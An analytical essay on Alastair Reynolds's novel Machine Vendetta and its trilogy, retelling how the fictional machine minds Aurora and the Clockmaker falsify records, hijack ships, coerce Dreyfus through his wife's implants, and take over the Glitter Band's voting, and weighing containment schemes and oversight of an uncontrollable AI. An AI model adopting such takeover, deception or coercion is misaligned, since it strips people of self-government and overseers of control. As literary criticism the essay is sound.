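# Alastair Reynolds's "Machine Vendetta" and the rogue machine minds of the Glitter Band

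## The Glitter Band, its police, and the origins of Aurora and the Clockmaker

*Machine Vendetta* is a science fiction novel by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds, published by Gollancz and Orbit in January 2024. It is the third novel, and apparently the last, about Tom Dreyfus, an officer in a small police force called Panoply. Panoply protects the voting rights of 100 million people who live in 10,000 space habitats around the planet Yellowstone. Two machine minds, Aurora and the Clockmaker, are fighting each other inside the computer networks that those people depend on. Both began as copies of human beings, and Panoply cannot reliably control either. Their fight starts at the end of the first Dreyfus novel and continues as the third opens.

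Reynolds worked as an astronomer at the European Space Agency's research centre in the Netherlands from 1991 to 2004, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*. He then left to write full time. By then he had published four novels in the Revelation Space future history, which also includes the Dreyfus books.

Gollancz published the first Panoply novel, *The Prefect*, in April 2007. The book leaves its main conflict open, but Reynolds did not return to it for more than ten years. He then renamed the book because he had come to think *The Prefect* was one of his weaker titles and wanted the Panoply stories to look like a small series within the larger one. The paperback of 2 November 2017 is called *Aurora Rising*, which a LibraryThing reader fairly described as something of a spoiler. *Elysium Fire* followed in January 2018.

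Readers of the earlier Revelation Space novels already knew how things would end for Yellowstone. Reynolds's *Glossary for the REVELATION SPACE universe* dates the collapse to 2510, when the Melding Plague, a nanotechnological virus of probably alien origin, ends the golden age in which Dreyfus lives. *Russell Letson Reviews Elysium Fire by Alastair Reynolds* (2018) compares the effect to reading an Arthurian adventure knowing what awaits Lancelot.

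### Ten thousand societies and one voting system

The Glitter Band is a ring of habitats. Each holds 10,000 people on average, and its citizens may live more or less as they like. In the Grevenboich Spindle, adults have turned their bodies back into those of infants and given up most of their higher faculties, keeping just enough language to take part in votes. A reviewer on Goodreads recalls a habitat where every citizen stays in virtual-reality stasis. The matriarch of House Perigal has replaced her legs with a grafted fish's tail and keeps the legs as a walking drinks tray.

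These places share a voting system. Implants in the citizens' heads connect them to their habitat's polling core, a large computer that sends out the questions and relays the answers. The network runs thousands of polls a day, too many for anyone to think about, so most people let software in their implants answer all but the most important ones. Machines are therefore already casting most of the votes in the Glitter Band, with the citizens' consent, long before Aurora makes any move.

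The same implants give access to abstraction, the shared data and virtual-reality network that overlays daily life. People use it to talk to one another, run their medical programmes and change how they look to others. Losing it is a serious shock. In the first chapter of *Aurora Rising*, a Panoply deputy cuts off House Perigal and supposes that, to the technician beside her, it must feel like the drop of a guillotine.

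A short agreement, the Common Articles, sets the rules every habitat must follow. It is an offence everywhere to withhold someone's vote, vote fraudulently or restrict someone's access to abstraction. Each habitat writes its own laws and punishments for everything else. A habitat that breaks the Articles can face censure and, at worst, the loss of all trade and communication with the others, as Grossberg explains in *Alastair Reynolds' Machine Vendetta blends space opera and a police procedural*.

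House Aubusson makes its living from the Glitter Band's weighted voting system, which the blog review *The Prefect Aurora Rising* (2024) describes. If a citizen backs a decision that turns out well for the Glitter Band, that citizen's later votes count for more than one. If the decision turns out badly, the weight goes down again. Aubusson admits only people whose votes carry a high weight (the reviewer remembers a minimum of about 1.5), so lobbyists court them. They can't simply sell their votes to the highest bidder, because a run of bad votes would ruin them. The reviewer also sees a weakness in the system, since somebody, or something, has to judge which decisions were good.

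Letson calls this arrangement "radically voluntarist". Grossberg, who writes for a libertarian society, thinks this description goes too far, because consent means little unless people can later withdraw it and leave. He points to a habitat in one of the earlier books that practises "voluntary tyranny" and allows no escape. Grossberg's view is more convincing, because a person can keep the vote and access to abstraction but still live as a prisoner, and Panoply has no authority to intervene.

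### A police force with almost no powers

Panoply is the only authority that covers the whole ring, and it is small. A deputy in *Machine Vendetta* says it has a thousand officers, called prefects. That is one for every ten habitats, or every 100,000 citizens. Local constables deal with ordinary crime, and Chasm City, the large settlement on Yellowstone itself, has its own police.

Recruits start as cadets and work their way up to field prefect, the rank at which they are experienced enough to police the habitats. Ten permanent senior prefects rank above the field prefects and work mostly from Panoply's own habitat. The supreme prefect, Jane Aumonier, ranks above them all. Dreyfus has turned down promotion to senior more than once. His two deputies are Thalia Ng, an expert on polling cores, and Sparver Bancal, a hyperpig, a being of human-level intelligence bred from pig and human stock.

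The Perigal case shows what the force can do within its remit. Dreyfus charges the matriarch with tampering with the polling apparatus and puts the whole habitat under lockdown, which bars all ships and messages for up to a century. Residents and visitors get ten minutes to contact the outside world first. Thalia objects that some of the people trapped there only came to visit and may die before the lockdown ends. Sparver replies that they should have researched the habitat before coming. Six people die in the operation, a number Aumonier finds "entirely acceptable".

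Thalia's first audit uncovers a small fraud. House Perigal had tilted the results of at least eight polls, all of them marginal and on minor matters. She tells the senior prefects that she can't imagine anyone biasing a major vote to a useful degree, because Panoply watches those so closely. She may well be right, but a rigged major vote turns out to be the wrong thing to worry about.

Prefects carry whiphounds as standard, rather than guns. A whiphound is a robot whip with a handle the size of a truncheon. When released, it extends a thin filament, stands on the coiled end and moves by itself, faster than a person can run. It can scout a building, gather evidence, guard a prisoner or hold back a crowd. The filament has a blunt edge for gripping and a cutting edge that goes through almost any material. Prefects are lightly armed, but a whiphound can still do serious harm. In the opening chapter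 of *Elysium Fire*, one breaks a medic's ankle when the medic steps over a line, and another removes a dying man's head so that Panoply can examine his implants. Prefects also have standing permission to kill anyone who attacks them.

Panoply needs the citizens' permission to use heavier weapons, such as plasma rifles, and seeks it through an emergency poll of the entire Glitter Band. The poll doesn't take long, as Elitist Book Reviews' *The Prefect* (2018) notes, and Panoply's leaders must make their case for the extra authority. In principle, this is a strong safeguard against a police coup, but it assumes that there will be time for a vote and that voters will see the danger as the police do. In the first novel, Panoply's leaders end up overriding a "no" vote.

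### Two minds copied from people

Simulated people are common in Reynolds's future, and his glossary distinguishes two main kinds. A beta-level simulation is software that mimics a person's behaviour. It can pass for its original in conversation, and it has few or no legal rights. Dreyfus spends much of his working life interviewing the beta-levels of murder victims. An alpha-level simulation is a running copy of the mind itself, made from an exact or nearly exact scan of the brain's structure, and it goes on developing after the scan.

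The scientist Calvin Sylveste tried to make alpha-level simulations of eighty people, including himself. They became known as the Eighty. All of them died, and according to TV Tropes, their simulations became corrupted or went irreversibly insane.

Aurora Nerval-Lermontov, whose family was rich enough to own an asteroid, was one of the Eighty. *The Prefect Aurora Rising* traces the novel's main plot back to Sylveste's experiment, and a LibraryThing reader describes Aurora as the homicidal computer replica of a long-dead woman. Her copy lasted and became extremely powerful software that could control ships and robots remotely and hide from anyone who might oppose it. Whether it also went insane, as some copies did, is debatable. According to the publisher's description of *Aurora Rising*, Aurora "may once have been human but certainly isn't now".

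The Clockmaker, the most feared killer in the Glitter Band, began as a simulation of Philip Lascaille, an explorer who had encountered the Shrouders. These unseen aliens are presumed to have built the Shrouds, artefacts on the scale of stars. Somebody later scanned Lascaille and sent the simulation back to the Shrouders, who turned it into the Clockmaker. People believed that he had killed himself. The Clockmaker tells Dreyfus about the scanning near the end of *Aurora Rising*, and Dreyfus takes the account seriously enough to promise to bring the people responsible to justice.

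Before the events of the first novel, the Clockmaker lived in a research centre in the Glitter Band, where it built clocks and later started killing people. A nuclear strike ended the killings, and nearly everyone believed it had also destroyed the Clockmaker.

The Clockmaker left a mechanical device, the scarab, on Jane Aumonier's neck. It threatens her life if she sleeps or if anyone comes within seven metres of her. She runs Panoply while floating alone in the middle of a spherical room, where visitors wear a tether that stops them at a safe distance, and she attends meetings as a projection. Dreyfus finds it harder each year to remember what her face looked like when she laughed. Elitist Book Reviews says she has lived this way for eight years, while accounts of the novel more often date the killings to nine years before the story starts, but the difference doesn't affect the plot.

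Part of the Clockmaker survived the strike, and Panoply recovered it. A secret unit called Firebrand took charge of the remains and studied them. Aumonier eventually ordered Firebrand to shut down, but its members disobeyed and moved their prisoner to the Ruskin-Sartorious Bubble, a quiet habitat of 960 people that had never given Panoply any trouble.

### What happens in *Aurora Rising*

Dreyfus works all this out backwards, from a massacre to its motive. It is easier to follow in order of cause.

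Aurora means to take over the Glitter Band and claims to be doing so for the citizens' own good. Its plan is based on a forecast of catastrophe, which it got by enslaving a crew of Conjoiners, humans who link their minds together, inside the Nerval-Lermontov asteroid and forcing them to look into the future. The Clockmaker was the only intelligence within reach that could stop the takeover, so Aurora struck at it first.

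The flame of a starship's drive had sliced Ruskin-Sartorious almost in half and killed everyone inside. Suspicion at first fell on the *Accompaniment of Shadows*, the only starship that had been near the habitat in recent weeks. Its crew were Ultras, the permanent starfarers whom settled people tend to distrust. The captain convinced Dreyfus that his crew were innocent, but other Ultras destroyed the ship before the inquiry was finished, perhaps hoping to settle the matter. Dreyfus kept investigating. He and Sparver questioned the beta-levels of the dead and learned about the Clockmaker. They then followed the habitat's communication records to the asteroid, where an escaped Conjoiner named Clepsydra told them about Aurora.

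The attack failed because Firebrand had learned that it was coming and moved the Clockmaker out in time, but the 960 residents stayed behind.

Meanwhile Thalia had written a fix for the loophole that House Perigal had exploited. Panoply sent her to install it by hand in four habitats where it expected technical difficulties, before giving it to the other ten thousand or so. This precaution was sensible, but it gave Aurora a way in. When Thalia finished the last installation, in House Aubusson, abstraction failed in all four habitats. The servitors, robots that do the habitats' everyday work, began rounding up and killing citizens. Thalia and a group of survivors barricaded themselves in the tower that held the polling core.

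Her earlier reassurance to the senior prefects now looks different. Panoply had worked to stop anyone corrupting a count, but Aurora wanted the machines that did the counting, and everything connected to them, rather than the count itself. A trusted officer carrying a security patch could help it more than any amount of vote-rigging.

It also had help inside Panoply from Sheridan Gaffney, the senior prefect in charge of internal security, who had come to believe that the Glitter Band needed firmer control. He stole the plans for war machines called weevils, and the servitors in the captured habitats started building them. With the four habitats already cut off and Dreyfus out of contact in the field, he talked the other seniors into voting Aumonier out of her post. He murdered Clepsydra and framed Dreyfus, and gave himself away only when he tried to interrogate Dreyfus.

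By then the weevils had left the first four habitats. When a swarm reaches a new habitat, the weevils break it up and turn the material into more weevils, which set off for the next. Aurora contacted Panoply directly and told it to stand down. Aumonier, back in charge, refused. Her analysts simulated the coming war and found that Panoply had virtually no chance of winning.

She then told Dreyfus about Firebrand. He tracked its members to an abandoned settlement on the surface of Yellowstone and went in to find the Clockmaker, while Sparver went to stop Gaffney, who was on his way with bombs to destroy it, as Aurora had tried to do at Ruskin-Sartorious. Dreyfus explained the situation to the Clockmaker, and it knocked him out and left, so he was only partly responsible for its release.

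When he wakes, the Clockmaker has uploaded itself into the Glitter Band's data network and attacked Aurora. Aurora can no longer direct the weevils properly, and the prefects, this time with the Ultras on their side, are destroying them. But Aurora has not been defeated and the Clockmaker is still free, as both have scattered themselves through the habitats' networks. The blog review *Elysium Fire & Machine Vendetta* (2025) rightly says that the problem was only postponed.

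### The bargain in *Elysium Fire*

*Elysium Fire* takes place two years later and keeps the two machines mostly in the background. Implants are overheating and killing their owners, apparently at random and at a growing rate. Devon Garlin, a popular agitator, is using public anger at Panoply's conduct in the first crisis to persuade habitats to leave the Glitter Band, and about a dozen do. Garlin is an heir of the Voi family, whose ancestor Sandra Voi gave the Glitter Band its implants and polling cores. Without Panoply's knowledge, the family has kept a secret way into the voting system ever since. Its heads have used it to nudge results away from dangerous choices, because they believe an absolute democracy could otherwise vote itself out of existence. Aurora troubles Dreyfus from time to time, and SFFWorld's *MACHINE VENDETTA by Alastair Reynolds* recounts that he makes a secret deal with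 Aurora for the greater good. Few people know about the deal, but Aurora does not forget it.

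## How the two machines drive the plot of "Machine Vendetta"

A NetGalley reviewer explains that the deal gave Aurora access to Panoply's computers to fight the Clockmaker. Dreyfus has felt guilty about the deal ever since. It seemed to work for some years, as neither machine could destroy the other and the prefects could mostly get on with local business. Ben Jeapes, reviewing the novel for the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA), writes that the two machines tend not to bother anyone as long as they stay equally strong.

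### The years between the books

Reviewers disagree about when the story takes place. SFFWorld and Sarah Deeming, writing for the British Fantasy Society, put it four years after *Elysium Fire*. The website Geek Chocolate puts it at about six, and Yev, a reader on Goodreads, also says six. Six is the better figure, because the four years in the publisher's description run from a decision that Dreyfus made between the books. Yev attributes the confusion to the characters' repeated mentions of events from four years ago, which Reynolds never wrote up in an earlier book. Yev searched the text, counted twenty such references, and worried about having forgotten part of the series. A LibraryThing reader wondered about a missed short story.

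At about that time, somebody tried to deal with both machines at once and failed. Clegg (2024), in *Machine Vendetta (SF)*, lists the after-effects of this attempt and a conspiracy to continue it among the novel's main sources of trouble. Dreyfus was then investigating one of his most dangerous adversaries. The case became too personal, so he arranged for a colleague, Ingvar Tench, to continue it.

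Tench had held a senior post in Panoply's tactical room. In the opening chapter, Thalia remembers that Tench moved to field duty nearly four years ago and that she supervised Tench's first six months there. Nobody in the chapter connects the move with Dreyfus's inquiry, but the dates fit, and a field prefect who travels alone between habitats would have had good cover for a private investigation.

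### Tench goes to the wrong habitat

Tench is due to fly home when her schedule changes to add an inspection at Transtromer, a small habitat whose name she doesn't recognise. According to her briefing, it has trade, visitors and even a little tourism. She finds the short notice slightly odd but decides that somebody wants to save fuel. She confirms the change twice and leaves her armour in the ship.

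The ship has taken Tench to Stadler-Kremeniev, a habitat with a vicious grudge against Panoply. She can't identify it from the window, because hundreds of other habitats are also grey and wheel-shaped. The dock is cold, damp and deserted. Tench tells herself the welcoming party must be late, or the message never got through, and rides a small rail car down to the rim.

To Panoply, the same events look like Tench's own decision. Aumonier calls her and gets no answer, and the dock attendant tries to take control of her ship remotely but can't. Gaston Clearmountain, a senior prefect, tells Thalia that Tench "has chosen to walk into a watchlisted habitat" without backup. Dreyfus is the nearest officer, twenty minutes away, and when he arrives her ship is already docked and dark. A mob kills her, according to SFFWorld.

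Somebody had secretly taken over Tench's navigation and communications, as the website SciFi Mind explains. She probably wouldn't have gone to Stadler-Kremeniev alone if she had known it was her destination, so whoever did this gave her a false name for the place and a dull errand there. Readers know from the first chapter that she went in good faith, but Panoply doesn't, and Jeapes describes it as torn over whether she meant to die.

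### Cranach, the lemurs and Mercy Sphere

The suicide theory appeals to Panoply partly because another prefect seems to have done something similar. Six months earlier Mizler Cranach, a hyperpig, turned his ship's weapons on Valsko-Venev, a forested habitat whose inhabitants are intelligent lemurs. The attack lasted ninety seconds and, according to Geek Chocolate, burned the woodland and breached the hull. Cranach died when the habitat fought back.

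The apparent motive was revenge for the way Valsko-Venev had treated hyperpigs. People in the Glitter Band found this easy to believe, although Cranach's conduct until then had been faultless. When Thalia insists that Tench was the last person to do anything reckless, Clearmountain answers that people said much the same about Cranach. He also hints that whoever trained them may be at fault, since Thalia had mentored Tench and another of Dreyfus's former pupils had apparently mentored Cranach.

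A second reviewer on NetGalley mentions that somebody hacked another ship besides Tench's, but doesn't say whose. Cranach's is the obvious candidate, and if his ship was hacked, he may have been as innocent as Tench.

Either way, the attack does lasting damage by spreading distrust of prefects and hatred of hyperpigs, and the hatred leads to reprisals. Mercy Sphere is a refuge run by the Ice Mendicants, a religious order in which humans and hyperpigs live as equals. The Mendicants take in people who escape from captivity, and they have been asking Panoply for more protection since Cranach's attack. On the day Tench dies, a capsule docks with four hyperpigs aboard, alive but unresponsive. The Mendicants have barely begun to disconnect them from life support when bombs implanted in the hyperpigs go off.

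The bombers have some technical skill. Until the last few minutes, they hid the capsule inside a nonvelope, an invisibility screen made of programmable matter. The device is illegal, but hundreds of families and businesses could obtain one. The bombs were incendiaries, which burned people and left the station mostly intact. Thalia notes that anyone with these resources could have planted something far stronger, and she finds the restraint repulsive.

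No reviewer blames either machine for this bombing, which may have a purely human cause. Thalia tells Sister Drusilla, one of the Mendicants, that it belongs to a pattern of escalating grudges involving many people. Even if somebody staged Cranach's attack, citizens of the Glitter Band built the next bombs themselves.

The two emergencies also compete for Panoply's resources. Panoply diverts medical and technical squads bound for Mercy Sphere to Stadler-Kremeniev, leaving Thalia to wait among the dead and injured. When Sister Drusilla asks why Panoply ignored six months of warnings, Thalia answers that there are too few prefects to be everywhere at once. Even Aumonier depends on software to decide which habitats she should watch. When the feed from Stadler-Kremeniev fills her wall of screens less than an hour after the bombing, she first thinks the software has made a mistake. It is right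 this time, but Panoply will soon have good reason to doubt what its computers show.

### Two inquiries into altered records

According to Publishers Weekly (2023), Dreyfus and Sparver investigate Tench's death while Thalia looks into Cranach's attack. Neither case looks promising, since almost nothing suggests that Tench and Cranach were anything but rogue officers, according to the blog Last Page Books. Dreyfus relies on instinct and his judgement of his colleagues, and Aumonier trusts him enough to let him investigate.

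Thalia has to go back to Valsko-Venev to reopen a case that her superiors consider closed. The lemurs there pick food from the trees and sing to one another across the forest. She tries some of their berries and grows so drowsy and contented that she decides to leave before she forgets she has another life. Her hosts' charm makes it easy to overlook how angry they still are about the attack. She eventually finds a connection between Cranach and Tench, which points to a conspiracy that began inside Panoply.

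Tench had a daughter, Hafdis, whom nobody at Panoply knew about. Hafdis wants to join the force after her mother's death. Last Page Books mentions a slightly overeager rookie, possibly Hafdis, who works with Dreyfus on the case. The first NetGalley reviewer suggests that Hafdis may not be what she appears to be.

The greatest difficulty for both inquiries is that somebody has been changing the evidence. Geek Chocolate describes computer records that somebody could overwrite or erase to hide a crime or accuse the wrong person. The prefects can't trust incoming messages, and the walls of their own headquarters may be listening. Jeapes goes further, saying somebody has reprogrammed Panoply's systems so deeply that the organization no longer knows what is real.

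This makes a clean record less reliable as evidence. If the logs show that Tench chose her own course, that may only mean the intruder was thorough. The prefects can still draw on what they learn in person and what they know about each other. Yev describes the book as almost entirely going from place to place and talking to people. That is the convention in most detective stories, but here it is also the method that would be hardest for a machine to corrupt. It still has limits when some of the people are lying.

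Suspicion falls on Aurora and the Clockmaker, since both can insert themselves into any software or simulation. Aurora had the easier route into Panoply because Dreyfus had provided it. But Geek Chocolate reasonably objects that both machines run on the Glitter Band's networks, so neither should want to cause serious disruption there unless something new has upset the balance.

### What the machines tell Dreyfus

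Dreyfus's wife is recovering under the care of the Ice Mendicants. During one of his visits, Aurora takes over the implants in her head and speaks to him through her. Aurora warns him that the Clockmaker is trying to capture it and will then control the whole Yellowstone system unopposed, as SciFi Mind recounts.

SFFWorld adds that Aurora is prepared to use Dreyfus's wife to make him do what it wants. Aurora has already shown him that it can reach her by speaking through her, and he knows from the implant deaths in *Elysium Fire* that she could be killed.

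The Clockmaker approaches Dreyfus inside Panoply, in the Necropolis, which holds the simulations of dead people that prefects question. It appears as a hooded figure whose face he can't see, but he recognises it at once. It gives him an ultimatum that he must contain and destroy Aurora.

So each machine wants protection from its rival, and SciFi Mind indicates that each is trying to trap the other. Dreyfus has no good option, because helping either one win would remove the only thing holding it back. He also can't explain his position to Panoply without admitting to the bargain. He does confide in another prefect, who then has to decide whether to report him, as her duty requires.

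### Catopsis and Abacus

Dreyfus learns that somebody is running an illegal programme to contain both machines, which has upset the balance between them. Jim Mann explains on Goodreads that Panoply opposes the programme because the two machines keep each other in check, and capturing only one could be disastrous. A NetGalley reviewer says that the group behind the programme wrongly believes it has a way to trap them.

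Catopsis is very probably the name of this programme, or of the earlier attempt it grew from. SFFWorld calls Catopsis the subject of Tench's secret investigation, which Dreyfus had sanctioned. Another NetGalley reviewer says what Tench was investigating mattered to the war between Aurora and the Clockmaker, and that Dreyfus has to find out what she learned before one of them gains an advantage. The containment programme fits both descriptions, and nothing else in the reviews does. But no reviewer defines Catopsis or names the programme.

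The reviews also don't identify who ran it. The best clue is Publishers Weekly's mention of a conspiracy from within Panoply's ranks. If the conspirators ran it, Panoply had produced another secret group that thought it could manage a machine everyone else feared, as Firebrand did with the Clockmaker. Tench's death would then have a clear motive, since she had spent about four years investigating these people. One of the machines may also have wanted her out of the way, and the reviews don't establish who redirected her ship.

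A LibraryThing reader lists Abacus as a third AI suspect, beside the Clockmaker and Aurora, but says nothing more about it. The other reviewers write about two machines. Abacus may be a real third party or a false lead, and there is too little evidence to base a theory of the plot on it.

### The final contest

About two thirds through the novel, Aurora takes control of the Glitter Band. It announces that citizens no longer need to vote, and Grossberg notes how gently it puts this. Panoply barely escaped this disaster in *Aurora Rising*. Jeapes calls the takeover Panoply's darkest day.

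At Carcasstown, a habitat where workers break up old ships for parts, the Clockmaker has begun manufacturing what Geek Chocolate calls "glittering death machines". It has also started murdering again. Panoply therefore can't concentrate on destroying Aurora. Panoply has to bring Aurora under control before the Clockmaker can take advantage, and keep whatever is happening at Carcasstown from spreading to other habitats.

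At some point Panoply turns to nuclear weapons. Geek Chocolate says this happens when events get out of hand, and the LibraryThing reader who found the lemurs cute was disappointed that such an advanced society still had no better last resort. Carcasstown is the likely target, although neither reviewer says so. A bomb could destroy the factory there, but it might not destroy the Clockmaker. A nuclear strike had already failed to do that before the first novel, when the Clockmaker was much easier to find.

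Aurora is defeated in a different way. Dreyfus and Thalia have been following clues to Aurora's origins, which SciFi Mind says give Panoply a fighting chance. According to Deeming, the copy of Aurora Nerval-Lermontov was supposed to go into an artificial body, but it escaped.

Ross's Goodreads review gives the fullest account of what happens next. Aurora turns out to have a clone, who threatens to kill herself, and Aurora cares about her so much that it surrenders immediately and unconditionally. Daniel, another Goodreads reviewer, credits Dreyfus and Aumonier with working out the solution, and a third, Julie T., calls it entirely psychological. The plan doesn't require anyone to outthink Aurora or shut it down. It works only if Aurora values one human life more than the Glitter Band, and the reader has to accept that enough of the original woman survives in the machine for this to be true.

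Hafdis may well be the clone. She appears from nowhere, her supposed mother's colleagues have never heard of her, and one reviewer hints that her identity is false. This is a guess, since Ross doesn't name the clone. Ross also doesn't say whether the clone survives, or what Panoply does with Aurora after the surrender.

The Clockmaker's fate is even less clear. Michael Finocchiaro, on Goodreads, says the novel brings some closure to the conflict between the Clockmaker and Aurora, and Vadim, another reader, says the story comes to a showdown with both machines. Neither reveals whether Panoply destroys the Clockmaker, traps it or drives it away. This matters because Aurora can no longer hold the Clockmaker in check after surrendering.

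Panoply wins, but its authority is badly shaken. Jeapes reports the death of a well-liked character who had come through the earlier books unharmed. He doesn't name the character, but he probably doesn't mean Tench, since he discusses Tench's visit openly. Other named characters also die.

Dreyfus's story also ends here. Deeming was sure that readers had seen the last of him "as we currently know him". Geek Chocolate thinks another Dreyfus novel is unlikely, barring a miracle that gets around the speed of light. Ships in Reynolds's universe can't travel faster than light and take years or decades to reach another star, so the remark suggests that Dreyfus leaves Yellowstone on a starship.

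## Four answers to a machine that nobody can control

The people who know about Aurora and the Clockmaker disagree about what to do with them, and they try four answers over the three novels. Sheridan Gaffney, the senior prefect who betrays Panoply, wants Aurora to rule. Panoply officially holds that the citizens should go on ruling themselves. Firebrand, and later the people behind the illegal programme, try to lock the machines up in secret. Dreyfus relies for some years on the two machines, which are enemies, to hold each other back.

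### A guardian to make the hard choices

In *Machine Vendetta*, a voice tells the citizens, "There'll be no need for voting now, so I've lifted that burden from you." Spad53, who copied out the speech on Goodreads, credits it only to "one of the bad guys", and Grossberg quotes phrases from it without naming the speaker. The speaker is almost certainly Aurora. It tells people that they only ever had to make hard choices because it wasn't there to make them, which fits Aurora, who has wanted to govern since the first novel, better than the Clockmaker, who has never shown any interest in doing so.

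Aurora's offer is better than it sounds, because most citizens already let software cast nearly all their votes and would give up only the few decisions they still make themselves. In return, Aurora promises them easier lives, and it can say it has foreseen a disaster they know nothing about.

Gaffney has a different reason for wanting a guardian. Panoply isn't allowed to intervene when a habitat mistreats its citizens but still lets them vote and use abstraction. Jeapes explains that people may choose to be oppressed, as long as nobody coerces them. Gaffney can't accept this, and he has a point. Someone born into a cruel habitat never chose it, and a vote is little help to someone whose neighbours always outvote them. A ruler without Panoply's limits could intervene.

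He wants a ruler who can stop abuses, but the machine he picks and helps has no limits of any kind. It starts by killing citizens, and nobody would be able to stop it.

### Leaving it to the voters

Voters can reverse a bad decision at the next poll, but not if they have handed the polls to Aurora. This is the best argument for Panoply's refusal, and it implies that Panoply's own power must be subject to checks. A prefect in the third novel, whom Grossberg quotes, accepts this: "If we overreach ourselves, exercise our powers indiscriminately, we stand to be checked."

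The war with Aurora in the first novel tested this, when Panoply's leaders used heavy weapons that the citizens had refused them. There is a case for what they did. The weevils were taking whole habitats apart, and people in the captured habitats had lost abstraction, so they presumably had no say in whether anyone would rescue them. If Panoply had obeyed the citizens, there might soon have been no electorate left. But Aurora could say almost the same thing, since it too believed the danger was too great to leave to the voters. The difference is that Panoply went on running the polls afterwards, and the citizens could punish it.

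Some did, through the secessions in *Elysium Fire*. At the average population, the dozen or so habitats that left would hold about 120,000 people, a small loss in numbers. But Panoply has no authority over a habitat that has left, so people who were angry that it had ignored their votes also gave up the only force that guaranteed their right to vote.

According to SFFWorld, relations with some habitats are worse again by the third novel and insurrection is rising, though the attack on the lemurs must explain much of this. Resolute Reader's *Alastair Reynolds* (2024) describes Panoply as acting at times like "a benevolent dictatorship". That description is too harsh for a force that people can walk away from, but the weapons vote is the best evidence for it.

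Panoply turns to nuclear weapons in *Machine Vendetta*, and reviewers don't mention a poll. If Aurora was already running the voting system by then, Panoply could not have trusted the result of one.

### Experts who tell nobody

Somebody had to look after what was left of the Clockmaker. Firebrand's members could reasonably think they understood the danger better than anyone else and that publicity would only attract people who wanted to steal the remains or take revenge on them.

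Later events made Firebrand's disobedience easier to defend, but mostly through luck. The Clockmaker was the only intelligence that could resist Aurora, and it still existed because Firebrand had ignored the order to shut down. If the unit had obeyed, Aurora would probably have won. But the decision to turn to the Clockmaker when Panoply was losing came from Aumonier and Dreyfus, who were outside the unit, and all Dreyfus could do was explain the situation and hope.

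The argument for secrecy is stronger for the later programme. Both machines live in the networks that carry the polls, so Panoply can't ask the citizens whether to trap Aurora without Aurora finding out.

The secrecy probably didn't work, since both machines' warnings to Dreyfus show that they at least suspect traps are possible. The citizens and most of Panoply, however, certainly didn't know.

### Two enemies in balance

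Balance requires the least from Panoply, which doesn't have to outwit either machine. As long as Aurora and the Clockmaker are about equally strong, each has to spend its effort on the other. Balance also has the best record of the four answers, because it gave the Glitter Band several fairly quiet years.

It also explains why a programme to contain both machines could be worse than doing nothing. Jeapes says the programme would be safe if it contained them equally, but that nobody benefits if it lets one gain an advantage. If it contained only Aurora, the Clockmaker would no longer have to defend itself and could put everything it had been using against Aurora to other purposes. Containing only the Clockmaker would free Aurora in the same way. Even weakening one machine would be enough to free the other.

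To see how hard this is to get right, suppose each machine has its own trap, and each trap has an independent 90% chance of working. Both work 81% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. In the remaining 18%, one machine is trapped and the other is loose with no rival. If each trap works half the time, the risk of that outcome rises to 50%. Traps that never work carry no such risk, because the stalemate continues. To get the risk below 1%, each trap would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

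Real traps would also affect each other, because once one had closed, the second machine would know what to look out for. A single trap that caught both machines at once would avoid this problem, but its builders would have to be sure it worked before they used it, and they could hardly test it on anything else.

Leaving the Clockmaker loose would be worse than leaving Aurora loose. Jeapes calls one machine "sadistic and anti-life" and the other "merely megalomaniacal", which must mean the Clockmaker and Aurora in that order. Under Aurora, most people might survive but lose the vote, whereas the Clockmaker might kill them. Anyone who could trap only one machine would therefore do better to choose the Clockmaker, but Aurora would want that too. Each machine gains most from a trap that catches its rival, so each has a motive to help whoever is building one.

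Balance lasts only if somebody maintains it. When Dreyfus made his bargain with Aurora, he had no way to measure how much help was enough, and his partner enjoyed its position. *Publishers Weekly*, in a review of *Elysium Fire* that Hachette Book Group quotes, describes an AI that "tempts and mocks Dreyfus". By the third novel, Aurora can reach his wife's implants. Balance gave Panoply time, but nobody there seems to have had a good plan for using it.

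### Does a correct forecast give a right to rule?

Aurora's forecast came from Exordium, which Reynolds's glossary defines as a secret Conjoiner project concerned with acausal signalling, in effect getting information from the future. The captive Conjoiners saw the Glitter Band in ruins, and the first novel implies that the Melding Plague caused this. Looking ahead this way starts a new timeline, so the forecast showed what would happen if nobody acted, and people could still prevent it.

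The plague comes in 2510 and leaves what the glossary calls "mainly ruined habitats", so Aurora was right about the danger that others ignored.

A good case for Aurora would go further and consider the plague. In the glossary, people who keep their implants after the plague have to seal themselves inside armour to avoid contamination. This suggests that a ruler who could order 100 million people to give up their implants in time might have saved many of them. The citizens probably wouldn't have voted for that, because they use their implants to vote, talk to each other and stay well.

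Still, being right about the disaster doesn't show that Aurora could have prevented it, or that it had to rule in order to try. The first novel takes place roughly a century before the plague, so Aurora had plenty of time to publish the warning and argue for precautions, but it kept the warning secret. It may also have been protecting itself first and the citizens second, if at all, since it lives in the same networks and habitats that the plague will wreck.

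Panoply got the warning too, because Clepsydra, the escaped Conjoiner, told Dreyfus about the forecast. The forecast was correct, which gave Aurora a strong claim to be heard, but Panoply also had a duty to act on it. The plague came anyway. Jeapes notes that even at the end of the third book there is no clue as to how it happens, so readers can't tell whether Panoply tried to prevent it and failed or simply had too much else to do.

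### Secrecy and accountability

Panoply's decision to override the weapons vote was a more obvious breach of democracy than anything Firebrand did, but it was easier to put right because everyone knew about it. Citizens could complain, listen to an agitator or take their habitat out of the Glitter Band.

The 960 people in the Ruskin-Sartorious Bubble had none of those choices, because they didn't know what Firebrand had hidden among them. The secrecy was originally meant to protect the public, but when Firebrand learned that an attack was coming, it could not have evacuated the residents without explaining why, which would have exposed the secret.

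Aumonier did oversee Firebrand, but so few people knew about the unit that nobody noticed when it ignored her order to close. An overseer who can't check whether people have obeyed has very little control over them.

Dreyfus is more sympathetic, but his bargain with Aurora has the same fault. He acted for the greater good, and the heads of the Voi family thought they were doing the same when they nudged polls, but in each case nobody else judged the decision. Deeming writes that Dreyfus's earlier choices about Aurora have led directly to the present crisis, and that he can't come back from some of them. He eventually tells another prefect about the bargain, which allows someone else to hold him to account for the first time.

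The plots suggest that a secret group needs at least one outsider who knows what it is doing, can check, and has the power to stop it. None of the secret groups in the trilogy meets this minimum. The plots don't prove that every secret is wrong, since Panoply could hardly have announced a plan against Aurora over Aurora's own network.

### Overseeing a mind that controls what people see

If Aurora runs the polling cores, it can report any result it likes, so a finding that 99% of citizens were happy with its rule would be worthless. Even an honest count would not help much, because Aurora would also control abstraction, where people get their news and talk to each other, and could decide what they knew before they voted.

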